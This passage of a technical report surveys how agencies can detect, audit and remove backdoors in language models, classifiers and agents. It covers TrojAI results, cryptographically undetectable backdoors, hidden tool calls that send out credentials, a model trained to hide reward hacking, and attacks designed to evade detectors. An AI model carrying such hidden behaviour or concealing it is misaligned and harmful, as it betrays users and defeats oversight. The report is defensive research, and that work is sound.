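The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each sign. A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate c, which is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer, with a penalty for empty or repetitive answers. It falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present.

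The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that were meant to repeat a hostile phrase when they saw a deployment marker, and it wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code, based on whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. In one of those five, the candidate looked nothing like the real trigger but still worked. The scanner failed when the leaked fragments didn't include the trigger, or when the loss ranked other candidates above it.

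The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because near misses often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token marker set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate backdoors. In one model that Hughes and colleagues made, a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama". But an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

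Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the company's scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. The scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and Microsoft had not tested it on models that handle images as well as text.

Models could be less likely to leak triggers based on a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method ranked that text as the second most suspicious, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The experiment didn't use Microsoft's full range of settings, so the scanner might have found a little more.

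Hasan and Hossain's method requires only the ability to send text to the model and read its replies. The tester starts with an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", sends the model's answer back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. The text is meant to drift away from the opening and towards the model's fine-tuning data. In one chain that began with "Can you help me?", a backdoored model produced a question about what kind of data the user was working with, then a request to share it, and at the sixth step a planted output about a data breach.

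With 20 opening messages per model, the loop exposed five of six backdoored models, using at most 200 queries on each. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) succeeded, but sending the same message ten times worked for only one of the 120 message-model pairs.

These models were much easier to expose than ones built by a careful attacker would be. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and many of the triggers were plain requests such as "delete all files". The method also gave false alarms on one clean model, Llama-3.2, after it mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts. Two of the 20 chains flagged the clean version, but only one flagged the backdoored version. Stopping after four steps would have avoided the false alarms and still exposed all five models, but Hasan and Hossain chose that limit after seeing the results.

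ICLScan tests whether a model is unusually quick to learn a new backdoor. The tester writes a prompt with a series of examples, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with a bad response. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, while a backdoored one is more likely to give the bad response when it sees the made-up trigger. ICLScan's developers report near-perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know what kind of bad response to look for. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their backdoored Llama models, it detected about 42% of them.

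### Audits with a planted secret

None of these methods is much use against a secret loyalty, which may have no trigger. An agency can look for such a loyalty by having people or AI agents investigate the model freely. It can first test the investigators on a model in which another team has planted a secret.

Anthropic ran such an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward system used to train it, and to avoid revealing this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three uncovered the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

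Later that year, Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in about 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Today's agents are much more capable, so an agency should measure the rate again before deciding whether to rely on them. Agents can repeat an investigation hundreds of times, but someone still has to determine which findings are correct.

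The planted objective affected the model's answers to many ordinary requests, so the investigators had plenty of evidence to find. The results are therefore more relevant to a secret loyalty that influences many decisions than to, for example, a translation model that misbehaves on one sentence in a million, where investigators would see almost no evidence.

Investigators can also question the model about itself. According to Hughes and colleagues, some tampered models disclose the tampering when an auditor asks in the right way. Hasan and Hossain summarise another study in which backdoored models had to explain their answers and named the trigger word in about 17% of cases. The inputs already contained the trigger, so this method would help more with investigating a strange answer than with finding one.

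An agency that runs its own exercise in finding hidden behaviours should include clean models, because otherwise a team that always reports a hidden behaviour would get a perfect score. It could ask several teams to examine both a model trained to favour an invented company and a copy without that training. Giving some teams only an interface and others the weights would show how much access to the weights helps before the agency negotiates with a supplier.

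### Watching inputs and outputs during use

Once a model is in use, the attacker has to supply the trigger, so a detector only has to recognise an abnormal input or output instead of guessing the trigger.

Yi and colleagues designed BEAT for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. It uses a probe of a different kind, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. BEAT puts the request in front of each incoming message and checks whether the model still refuses. An ordinary message makes little difference, but one that contains the trigger switches off the refusal. To measure the change, BEAT samples ten short answers to the request alone and ten to the request with the message, and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes

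D = EMD(answers without the message, answers with it)

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. BEAT flags the message if D exceeds a threshold.

BEAT averaged an AUROC of 99.6% across several attacks and models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team could reach only through an interface. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of untriggered messages, BEAT caught every triggered one. At 1,000 untriggered messages a day, that would mean about 50 false alarms. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the AUROC fell to 93.7%, but using three harmful requests instead of one raised it to 96.5%.

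BEAT depends on the model's refusals, so it can't protect a model that the agency has set up to refuse very little. It would also miss a backdoor that makes the translation model write "exercise", because the trigger doesn't affect refusals.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's output instead. If poisoned examples make up 10% of a 10,000-example training set and all contain the same malicious sentence, the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times in three passes through the data, but on each clean example only three times. It therefore reproduces the sentence with abnormal confidence, which Wang and colleagues call "sequence lock". ConfGuard raises an alarm when the model gives more than ten consecutive tokens a probability above 0.99.

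ConfGuard needs only the probability of each chosen token and adds almost no delay. Wang and colleagues report that it caught nearly all triggered outputs in most tests, with few false alarms. In the main experiments, the malicious output was a fixed command to download and run a program. ConfGuard would miss a backdoor that mistranslates a single word, because it looks for a run of more than ten high-confidence tokens. Standard text, such as the header on a classified report, might produce such a run without any backdoor, so the agency should measure false alarms on its own documents.

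Other detectors look for odd words or faulty reasoning. ONION removes each word of a message in turn and checks whether the rest reads more naturally, which works for a nonsense trigger but not for one built from ordinary grammar. Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model to reason step by step and looks for a conflict between the reasoning and the answer. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) points out that some newer backdoors put the malicious step into the reasoning itself. The answer then follows from the reasoning, leaving no conflict to detect.

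An agency could compare the translation model's output with that of a second model from an unrelated developer. CleanGen, a method described by Wang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison token by token, but it needs a second model that is clean and uses the same vocabulary. The agency wouldn't need a shared vocabulary if it compared only how the two finished translations render important words, such as "attack". This check would double the computation, and analysts would have to settle the disagreements, but it doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like.

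An agent's actions can reveal a backdoor that its replies hide. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that work normally until the system date is in 2026, then add a hidden tool call that sends data to an outsider while the user sees the same reply as before. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the hidden call sends credentials and appears in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Monitoring the tool calls catches the backdoor, as does checking how the model's weights are distributed or sampling its outputs with more randomness, so that unlikely actions appear more often. For the agent on the classified network, the monitor could block any call that the user's task doesn't need. A backdoor that misuses a permitted call would be harder for it to catch, for instance one that copies a password into a report the agent was supposed to write.

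### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the threat statement as well as on access.

| Access | Model type | Suspected trigger and effect | Method | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and clean images | Image classifier with many labels | Small marking that gives every vehicle one label | Neural Cleanse | Large triggers; triggers that affect only one vehicle type |
| Weights and the means to train hundreds of similar models | Small classifier | Any kind the tester can plant | Detector trained on other models | Kinds not in the training collection |
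| Weights | Language model | Fixed phrase that causes a fixed reply or unsafe code | Microsoft's scanner | Topics and styles; triggers trained to ignore near misses |
| Weights and knowledge of the effect | Language model | Single token that switches off refusals or changes a label | Token look-up, filtered by ρ | Longer phrases |
| Weights, during use | Language model | Unknown trigger that starts harmful behaviour | Probe on activations | Signals in a direction the probe doesn't measure |
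| Output probabilities | Language model | Any trigger that produces one fixed sentence or command | BAIT before use; ConfGuard during use | Outputs that vary with the input |
| Text only | Fine-tuned language model | Ordinary phrases from heavily poisoned data | Self-feeding loop | Rare phrases; light poisoning |
| Text only, during use | Language model that refuses harmful requests | Words that switch off refusals | BEAT | Every effect other than lost refusals |
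| Text only, during use | Translation model | Any trigger that changes an important word | Comparison with an unrelated model | Errors that both models make |
| Tool-call records | Agent | Date or situation that causes an extra action | Tool-call monitoring | Harm done through permitted calls |
| Weights, training data and skilled investigators | Capable language model or agent | Secret loyalty with no trigger | Audit | Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs |

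## How far a clean result can be trusted

When a detector finds nothing, either the model is clean or the detector has missed a backdoor. Estimating the chance of a miss requires testing the detector on models without telling its developers which ones have backdoors. Most developers test on backdoors they planted themselves. The US government has run a much larger test with models hidden from the developers.

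### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme in 2020. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and NIST and its partners built models to test them on. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

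The programme imitated an agency that buys a finished model and never sees how the supplier trained it. In each round, the teams received labelled models to practise on, though in some later rounds they got only one clean model and one backdoored model. They then sent their software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models without a network connection or help from the team. Because a team could submit about twice a day and learn from each score, NIST held back a further set of models in most rounds to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test set.

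The testers built 19,264 models in 27 datasets and put backdoors in about half of the models. The first rounds used street-sign classifiers, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Some later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others were filters that tinted the whole picture. The programme later covered object detectors, text classifiers, malware detectors and agents in simulated worlds. It added large language models late, and they made up only 194 of the models, about 1%.

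Each detector gave a probability p that a model was backdoored. NIST at first scored the answers by cross-entropy:

−[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and a lower score is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. For a clean model, an answer of 0.9 scores 2.3 and an answer of 0.999 scores 6.9, although an agency that investigates every model above 0.5 would wrongly investigate this one in both cases. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. NIST later switched to AUROC, which measures only how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. That suits a research contest, but an agency also needs to know how high a detector's answer must be to justify an investigation.

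The table shows the best AUROC in each group of rounds for trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

| Type of model | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds in 2020 and 2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, two rounds | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Text classification, question answering and summaries, five rounds | 0.92 to 0.95 |
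| Agents in a simple grid world, two rounds | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Detectors that examined only the weights were faster and did well on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but they did much worse on large models, where a backdoor's traces are statistically insignificant.

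The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence than it looks. The round had only 12 test models and no further hidden set. If six of the 12 were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%. The backdoors were also easy to find, because each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply. When a tester gave one of these models the word "mercury", it would complete the planted phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

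The round included only backdoored models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. The programme's testers later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 language models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the AUROC fell to roughly the level of random guessing. A trigger that works only 30% of the time may still be good enough for an attacker, because a foreign service could easily put it in ten messages.

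Weak backdoors aren't always harder to find. When the testers made the same comparison in a round on smaller models that answer questions about a text, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. An agency would have to measure the effect on its own type of model.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a "security crisis". There are too many possible inputs to search, and newer triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models, a view that is consistent with the perfect scores only because that round was so easy. The programme did not cover agents built on language models or advanced reasoning models, so we can infer little from it about the agent on the classified network.

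False alarms were a problem throughout. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and the detectors flagged the resulting weaknesses as backdoors.

### Detectors against unfamiliar backdoors

NIST also tested detectors from three consecutive rounds on models from the other two rounds. Many did poorly outside their own round, even though all three rounds used image classifiers. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on models from their own round but badly on models from the rounds before and after.

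The most successful team in this comparison built detectors for the February 2021 round that also worked well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones, but by then it had been able to practise on models from both earlier rounds. Its December detectors had not done well on the February models, which were new. An agency using a detector faces the same problem, because an attacker can design a backdoor after the detector's developers have finished their work.

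Changing the task can reduce a scanner's accuracy more. Researchers adapted six scanners designed for image classifiers to work on object detectors. The scanners' average accuracy was 0.61 on a set of models about half of which were backdoored, so guessing would have given about 0.5. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for object detectors, averaged 0.94. ODSCAN's developers ran the comparison, so they may not have tuned the other scanners as carefully as their own.

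A small change in how an attacker plants a backdoor can make detectors less reliable. Before the Android malware round, the testers tried several existing detectors. The best had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one method of choosing the trigger. In another experiment, they trained linear probes to recognise when a language model's backdoor was active. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the planted reply came straight after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The probes' training data contained the triggers, an advantage a real tester would not have.

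Detectors for language models show similar drops in independent tests, as ICLScan did in those by Bullwinkel and colleagues. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning against one another. Defences designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model's architecture and safety training.

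Some published attacks failed too. Weight edits that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern ones, and backdoors that were supposed to carry over from one language to another failed to in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A tester who builds practice models from published instructions should therefore check that each backdoor works, because otherwise a detector's correct negative result may be counted as a miss.

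Li and colleagues call attacks on the embedding layer an open problem. This layer turns each token into a list of numbers before the rest of the model processes it. An attacker who can change the model file may be able to use altered numbers as the trigger, so the message needs no suspicious word. These attacks can evade defences that rely on assumptions about how a backdoored model behaves.

BEAT checks whether an incoming message stops the model from refusing a harmful request, so it assumes that the model would refuse the request without that message. If the altered numbers switch off refusals for every message, the model would answer the harmful request with or without the incoming message, and BEAT would raise no alarm. The agency could catch this particular trick by also checking that the model refuses the request when it is sent alone.

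An attacker who knows what a detector looks for can train the model to hide it. Lyu, who developed the attention-based detector AttenTD, also designed an attack that manipulates attention during training. Average attention to punctuation and other special tokens was then similar in clean and backdoored models. This shows that one possible warning sign can disappear while the backdoor still works, but not that the attack defeats AttenTD, which looks for attention that shifts to a trigger word.

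### What an alarm or a pass means

Suppose an agency scans 1,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The detector will flag nine of the ten backdoored models and about 49 of the 990 clean ones, so only nine of its roughly 58 alarms, or 15%, are real. About 941 models pass, one of them with a backdoor, so a model that passes still has about a 0.1% chance of being backdoored.

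The general formula for that last figure is

chance of a backdoor after a pass = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

where b is the base rate (the share of models that have a backdoor), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate.

Now suppose that the attackers know the detector and adapt their backdoors, so that it catches only two of the ten, or 20%. About 4% of its alarms are then real, and a model that passes has a 0.8% chance of being backdoored. That chance was 1% before the scan, so the official learns almost nothing from a pass. The agency probably wouldn't notice the change, because the number of alarms would only fall from about 58 to about 51.

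The base rate matters as much as the detector, as the table shows for the same false positive rate of 5%.

| Base rate | Alarms that are real, 90% detection | Backdoored after a pass, 90% detection | Alarms that are real, 20% detection | Backdoored after a pass, 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | 31% | 8.6% |
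| 50% | 95% | 9.5% | 80% | 46% |

About half of TrojAI's models were backdoored, as in the last row. If an agency used a detector with these rates on the models it ordinarily buys, where backdoors are presumably much rarer, a much larger share of its alarms would be false than in TrojAI's contest.

A second detector can help sort real alarms from false ones. If it had the same rates as the first and made independent errors, it would confirm about eight of the nine real alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones. But the errors may not be independent, since a natural weakness in a clean model could set off both detectors. Combining detectors from different TrojAI teams worked better than combining several from one team, perhaps because the different teams' methods had less in common.

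Nobody knows how common backdoors are in AI models. Few people have reported one in a model that the public uses, and the best-known report, about DeepSeek-R1, may describe an ordinary jailbreak. The low number of reports could mean that backdoors are rare or that people seldom find them.

Scanning many models doesn't settle the question either. With the 90% detector, 1,000 clean models would produce about 50 alarms, and 1,000 models including ten with backdoors would produce about 58. The number of false alarms typically varies by about seven between sets of that size, so the agency couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. A small error in the estimated false positive rate could also explain the extra alarms. If the true rate were 6% instead of 5%, 1,000 clean models would produce about 60. The agency would have to investigate every alarm to find out how many were real, and it still wouldn't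 know how many backdoors the detector had missed.

A base rate for all published models would be of limited use, because attackers choose their targets. A translation model that an intelligence agency is known to use attracts attackers more than a random upload to a sharing site. An official can instead put several plausible base rates and a pessimistic detection rate into the formula and see whether the decision changes. IAPS accepts that certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible.

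### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors would improve these odds, but some backdoors cannot be found by any practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two kinds of attack. A detector is "practical" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could find these backdoors.

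Their example is a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves loans. The company wants to sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The first attack uses digital signatures, the same technique that developers use to sign a model file:

1. The company trains a normal model and creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a check to the model, which uses the public key to look for a valid signature in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount.
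3. If there is no valid signature, the model answers normally. If there is one, it gives the answer the company wants.

A tester who can only send inputs to the backdoored model would have to forge a digital signature to see any difference from the original. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications couldn't produce a new one. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge signatures, which much of computer security already depends on. The method can be added to any classifier, however its developer trained it. But the proof doesn't show that the added check stays hidden from a tester who has the weights.

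The second attack is hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple type of model in which the developer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the rest. The attacker uses the correct training program and data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. A tester could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. A similar attack works on random networks with a single hidden layer and depends on a different hard problem.

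The drone classifier and the translation model have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the second proof doesn't cover these models. That doesn't show they are safe, because Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do the same with other popular training methods.

Their result also limits what tests for adversarial examples can show. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor through that method, the resulting classifier would have an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one.

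The second attack depends on control of the random numbers. An agency could block it by supplying those numbers itself and requiring proof that the company ran the training program correctly. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training alone. This defense helps only when the company's sole role is to provide computing power, because the agency has to know in advance exactly which program should run.

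In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor from cryptographic functions written directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models (Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). The backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning that a tester can't efficiently find an input that sets it off, even with access to the weights. This is a weaker property than being undetectable, since a tester might still notice that some weights look odd. Ordinary training wouldn't produce such a backdoor because the attacker has to write the weights directly, but a dishonest supplier could do so after training a model.

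### What poisoned data can and can't hide

Most backdoors that researchers have studied come from poisoned data. Kaneko proves that these backdoors can't have this kind of cryptographic protection if the attacker's secret enters the training only through the labels or planted replies. Suppose an attacker marks a set of examples using a secret rule for which inputs count as triggered, then trains a model on them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule from the examples. A defender who has the same number of correctly marked examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. So training can't plant a rule that is too complicated for any efficient program to learn from examples.

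Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. In the easy version, a single number in a secret position decided whether the input was triggered. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models told triggered from untriggered inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but on new inputs both they and the defender's models did no better than chance.

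The proof offers limited reassurance because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and a tester who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none. The proof is about working out the attacker's rule, and it doesn't show that anyone will notice a backdoor in the first place.

Kaneko also tested a defender who started with only the model and the planted reply, using a trigger-inversion tool to propose inputs. When the trigger was one or two pieces of text that had to appear together, this worked as well as having correctly marked examples. With three to eight pieces, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

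For the translation model, the result gives the agency a reason to keep its intercepted messages and their translations. If a foreign service planted the backdoor through mislabelled text and analysts later discover a false translation, they could potentially reconstruct the whole rule from a collection of triggered messages. They could then find other affected messages that don't contain the same words.

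### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, allow the attacker to change the model in any way, with or without poisoned data. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model that gives yes-or-no answers, and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from those inputs.
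3. The attacker makes an altered model that gives the wrong answer for the trigger and differs from the clean model on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can examine the whole model and knows which input to judge, so the game represents monitoring a model in use. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that scanning a model without a particular input can be hopeless.

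The game's guarantee depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger along with both models, they could make the clean and altered models look alike, and the defender could do no better than guess. Real attackers do choose their triggers. An enemy could pick the marking that the drone classifier is altered to recognise, so a guarantee from the game doesn't automatically protect the drone.

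With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on ε and on a measure of how flexible the type of model is, called the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that models of that type can label in every possible way. The best confidence the defender can guarantee is about

1 − c · VC · ε

where c is a constant, and it never falls below the 50% that comes from guessing. To reach it, the defender takes a small sample of other inputs and the model's answers to them, and uses these to predict the answer for the suspicious input. A small sample is unlikely to include any of the altered answers. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the model's actual answer differs.

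This guarantee is weak for a large network. If the network's VC dimension were a billion and the backdoor affected one input in a million, VC · ε would be 1,000. In the worst case, the defender could then do no better than random guessing.

With realistic computing power, defence is possible for any type of model that an efficient program can learn from examples. Defence can even be easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defensive check takes no longer than running the tree once.

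Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence against backdoors works for computer programs in general if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of code scrambling, is possible. The attacker scrambles the altered program so thoroughly that the defender can't find the part that handles the trigger.

A large enough neural network can imitate any such program, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. But the attacker in this proof writes the scrambled program directly, while someone who poisons data has to accept whatever training produces. The proof therefore doesn't show whether an efficient defence exists for models trained in the ordinary way.

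### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An agency may not need to find a backdoor if it can make the model give correct answers anyway. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, develop defences of this kind. A very simple model shows how one can work. Suppose the clean model multiplies its input x by 3, and an attacker has changed the answer for x = 7 from 21 to 0. The defender picks a random number r and uses the fact that, for the clean model,

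f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

With r = 100, the defender asks for f(107) and f(100), gets 321 and 300, and subtracts to get the correct answer, 21. The defender never sends the trigger to the model and doesn't need to know that 7 is special. If r leads to another altered input, the defender corrects the mistake by repeating the calculation with different random numbers and taking the most common answer.

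According to Christiano and colleagues, the proofs cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For "Fourier-heavy" functions, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The defender only needs to send inputs and read the answers, so there is no need to find a backdoor hidden in the weights. But the method depends on knowing a mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. Nobody knows such a relationship for photographs of tanks or translated sentences, so the proofs don't apply to the drone classifier or the translation model.

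Goldwasser and colleagues had already suggested a different method in 2022, adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. This can disrupt a trigger that makes only small changes, if the defender knows how large those changes can be. An attacker who knows how much noise the agency adds can use a larger trigger, and disrupting it may take so much noise that the model becomes useless on normal inputs. The nearest equivalent for the translation model would be to reword each message before translating it. That might break up a fixed trigger phrase, but an angry message would probably still sound angry, and no proof guarantees that the backdoor would stay inactive.

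## Deciding what to do with the result

A test can confirm a fault, raise a suspicion that nobody can confirm or rule out, or find nothing. In each case the authorising official can reject the model, repair it, restrict its use or accept the risk. The choice depends on the result, what other models are available and how much harm a failure would do.

### A confirmed fault

Rejecting a model because of an ordinary vulnerability often achieves little, since its replacement will probably have vulnerabilities too. Restricting how the model is used may cost less than replacing it. If a printed pattern makes the drone classifier label tanks as buses only below 50 metres, the agency can fly the drone higher or have a person check every label from a low flight. Accepting the risk makes sense when an attack does little harm, for example if it makes a translation clumsy but leaves the meaning intact.

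A confirmed backdoor is a much stronger reason to reject the model, because whoever planted it may have planted others that the tester missed. The agency should keep the model file as evidence and check everything else it has from the same source. Restricting a backdoored model works only if the agency controls every way the trigger could reach it. The agency can't do that when an adversary writes the messages that the model translates.

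Repair is worth considering if no other model can do the job and the tester has recovered the exact trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained backdoored image classifiers on pictures that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. The backdoor stayed inactive even when they tried to reactivate it. They could reactivate it after five existing repairs that did not use the real trigger, but their own new method, which uses a reconstructed trigger, kept attack success low.

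### A suspicion that nobody can settle

Suppose a scanner flags the translation model, but the tester can't find a trigger and the supplier won't release its training logs. The official still has to decide whether analysts may use the model. A rough rule is to reject it if

p × H > C

where p is the chance of a backdoor, H the harm it would do and C the cost of managing without the model. If the harm would be 50 times the cost, the official should reject the model whenever p is above 2%. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the rule explains why a suspicion may be enough to reject one of several similar image classifiers and not enough to reject the only model that translates a rare language.

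Restrictions reduce H. For example, the official could let analysts use the suspect model to sort messages, but require a human translator to read a message in the original before anyone acts on it.

The official can also order a repair without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied their repair method, OrthoPurify, to clean models and found that the models largely kept their performance. One model's score for describing pictures rose from 125 to 133. But a repair changes the model, so the tester has to repeat both the ordinary tests and the search for backdoors.

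### No finding

A clean result justifies accepting the risk only if the tests could have found a fault. If the testers had the model's weights, and their tools caught most planted backdoors of the kind described in the threat statement, the official can reasonably approve the model for work where people check its output. If the testers could only query the model through an interface, and the model will influence targeting, the official could well refuse, because the tests would probably have given the same result with a backdoor present.

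Repairing a model as a precaution is harder to justify when testing has raised no alarm. The repair may damage a good model, and it makes the existing test results out of date.

### Repair methods and their results

Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. They think existing methods can reduce the threat but can't make the defender certain that the model is clean.

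Further training on clean data is the simplest repair and doesn't require knowing the trigger, but backdoors often survive it, as they often survive safety training. Yang and colleagues tried it against six attacks on models that process both images and text. In one model that described pictures, five of the six backdoors still worked more than 83% of the time. In another model, which answered questions about pictures, the training cut one attack's success rate from 97% to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 84 to 9.

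A model can have normal accuracy after further training and still contain the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. After the model was trained on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, almost the same as a clean model (91.68%).

Pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean inputs, because the backdoor may use them. Fine-pruning adds training on clean data. In the picture-describing model, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of a small patch trigger from 99% to 0.6%, but a trigger blended faintly into the whole image still worked 87% of the time. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't predict how well fine-pruning will work.

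TrojAI's testers scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the accuracies on clean inputs. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% but lowers accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.81, the same as one that cuts attack success from 100% to 19% and leaves accuracy unchanged. The official should ask for the attack success and accuracy figures separately, because the first repair may suit a targeting system and the second a search tool.

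Unlearning trains the model to stop responding to a trigger. This normally requires knowing the trigger, but Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can suppress others. They planted eight backdoors in one language model, then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. Removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on data without triggers had no effect on the backdoors.

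An agency could therefore plant a backdoor of its own and remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived when the team removed other kinds. Each of the eight triggers also consisted of three unusual words, so the model may have learned only to ignore such strings. The method might not remove a backdoor triggered by an angry tone.

OrthoPurify is for models that someone has fine-tuned from a public original. It compares the changes that the suspect fine-tuning made to the weights with the changes from a few steps of clean fine-tuning. Most of the changes point in similar directions, but a few are nearly at right angles to anything in the clean version, and these carry the backdoor. The method subtracts them:

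W′ = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

where W is a table of the suspect model's weights, ΔW its difference from the original, and D the list of suspicious directions. With 64 clean examples, this cut attack success to zero in all 24 of the main tests, though in one of them the score on ordinary questions dropped from 70 to 61. It also beat an attacker who trained the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions, once the researchers had tightened the threshold for suspicion. But the method treats the original weights as clean, so it offers no protection if the original developer planted the backdoor.

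Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a repair for language models that requires no knowledge of the trigger:

1. Train the suspect model on ordinary data and on a new, harmless set of science questions.
2. Record h₀, the model's internal representation of the science questions.
3. Train the model to forget those questions by pushing their representation h towards the opposite of h₀, while it continues to practise on the ordinary data.

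The loss in step 3 is

L(ordinary data) + 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

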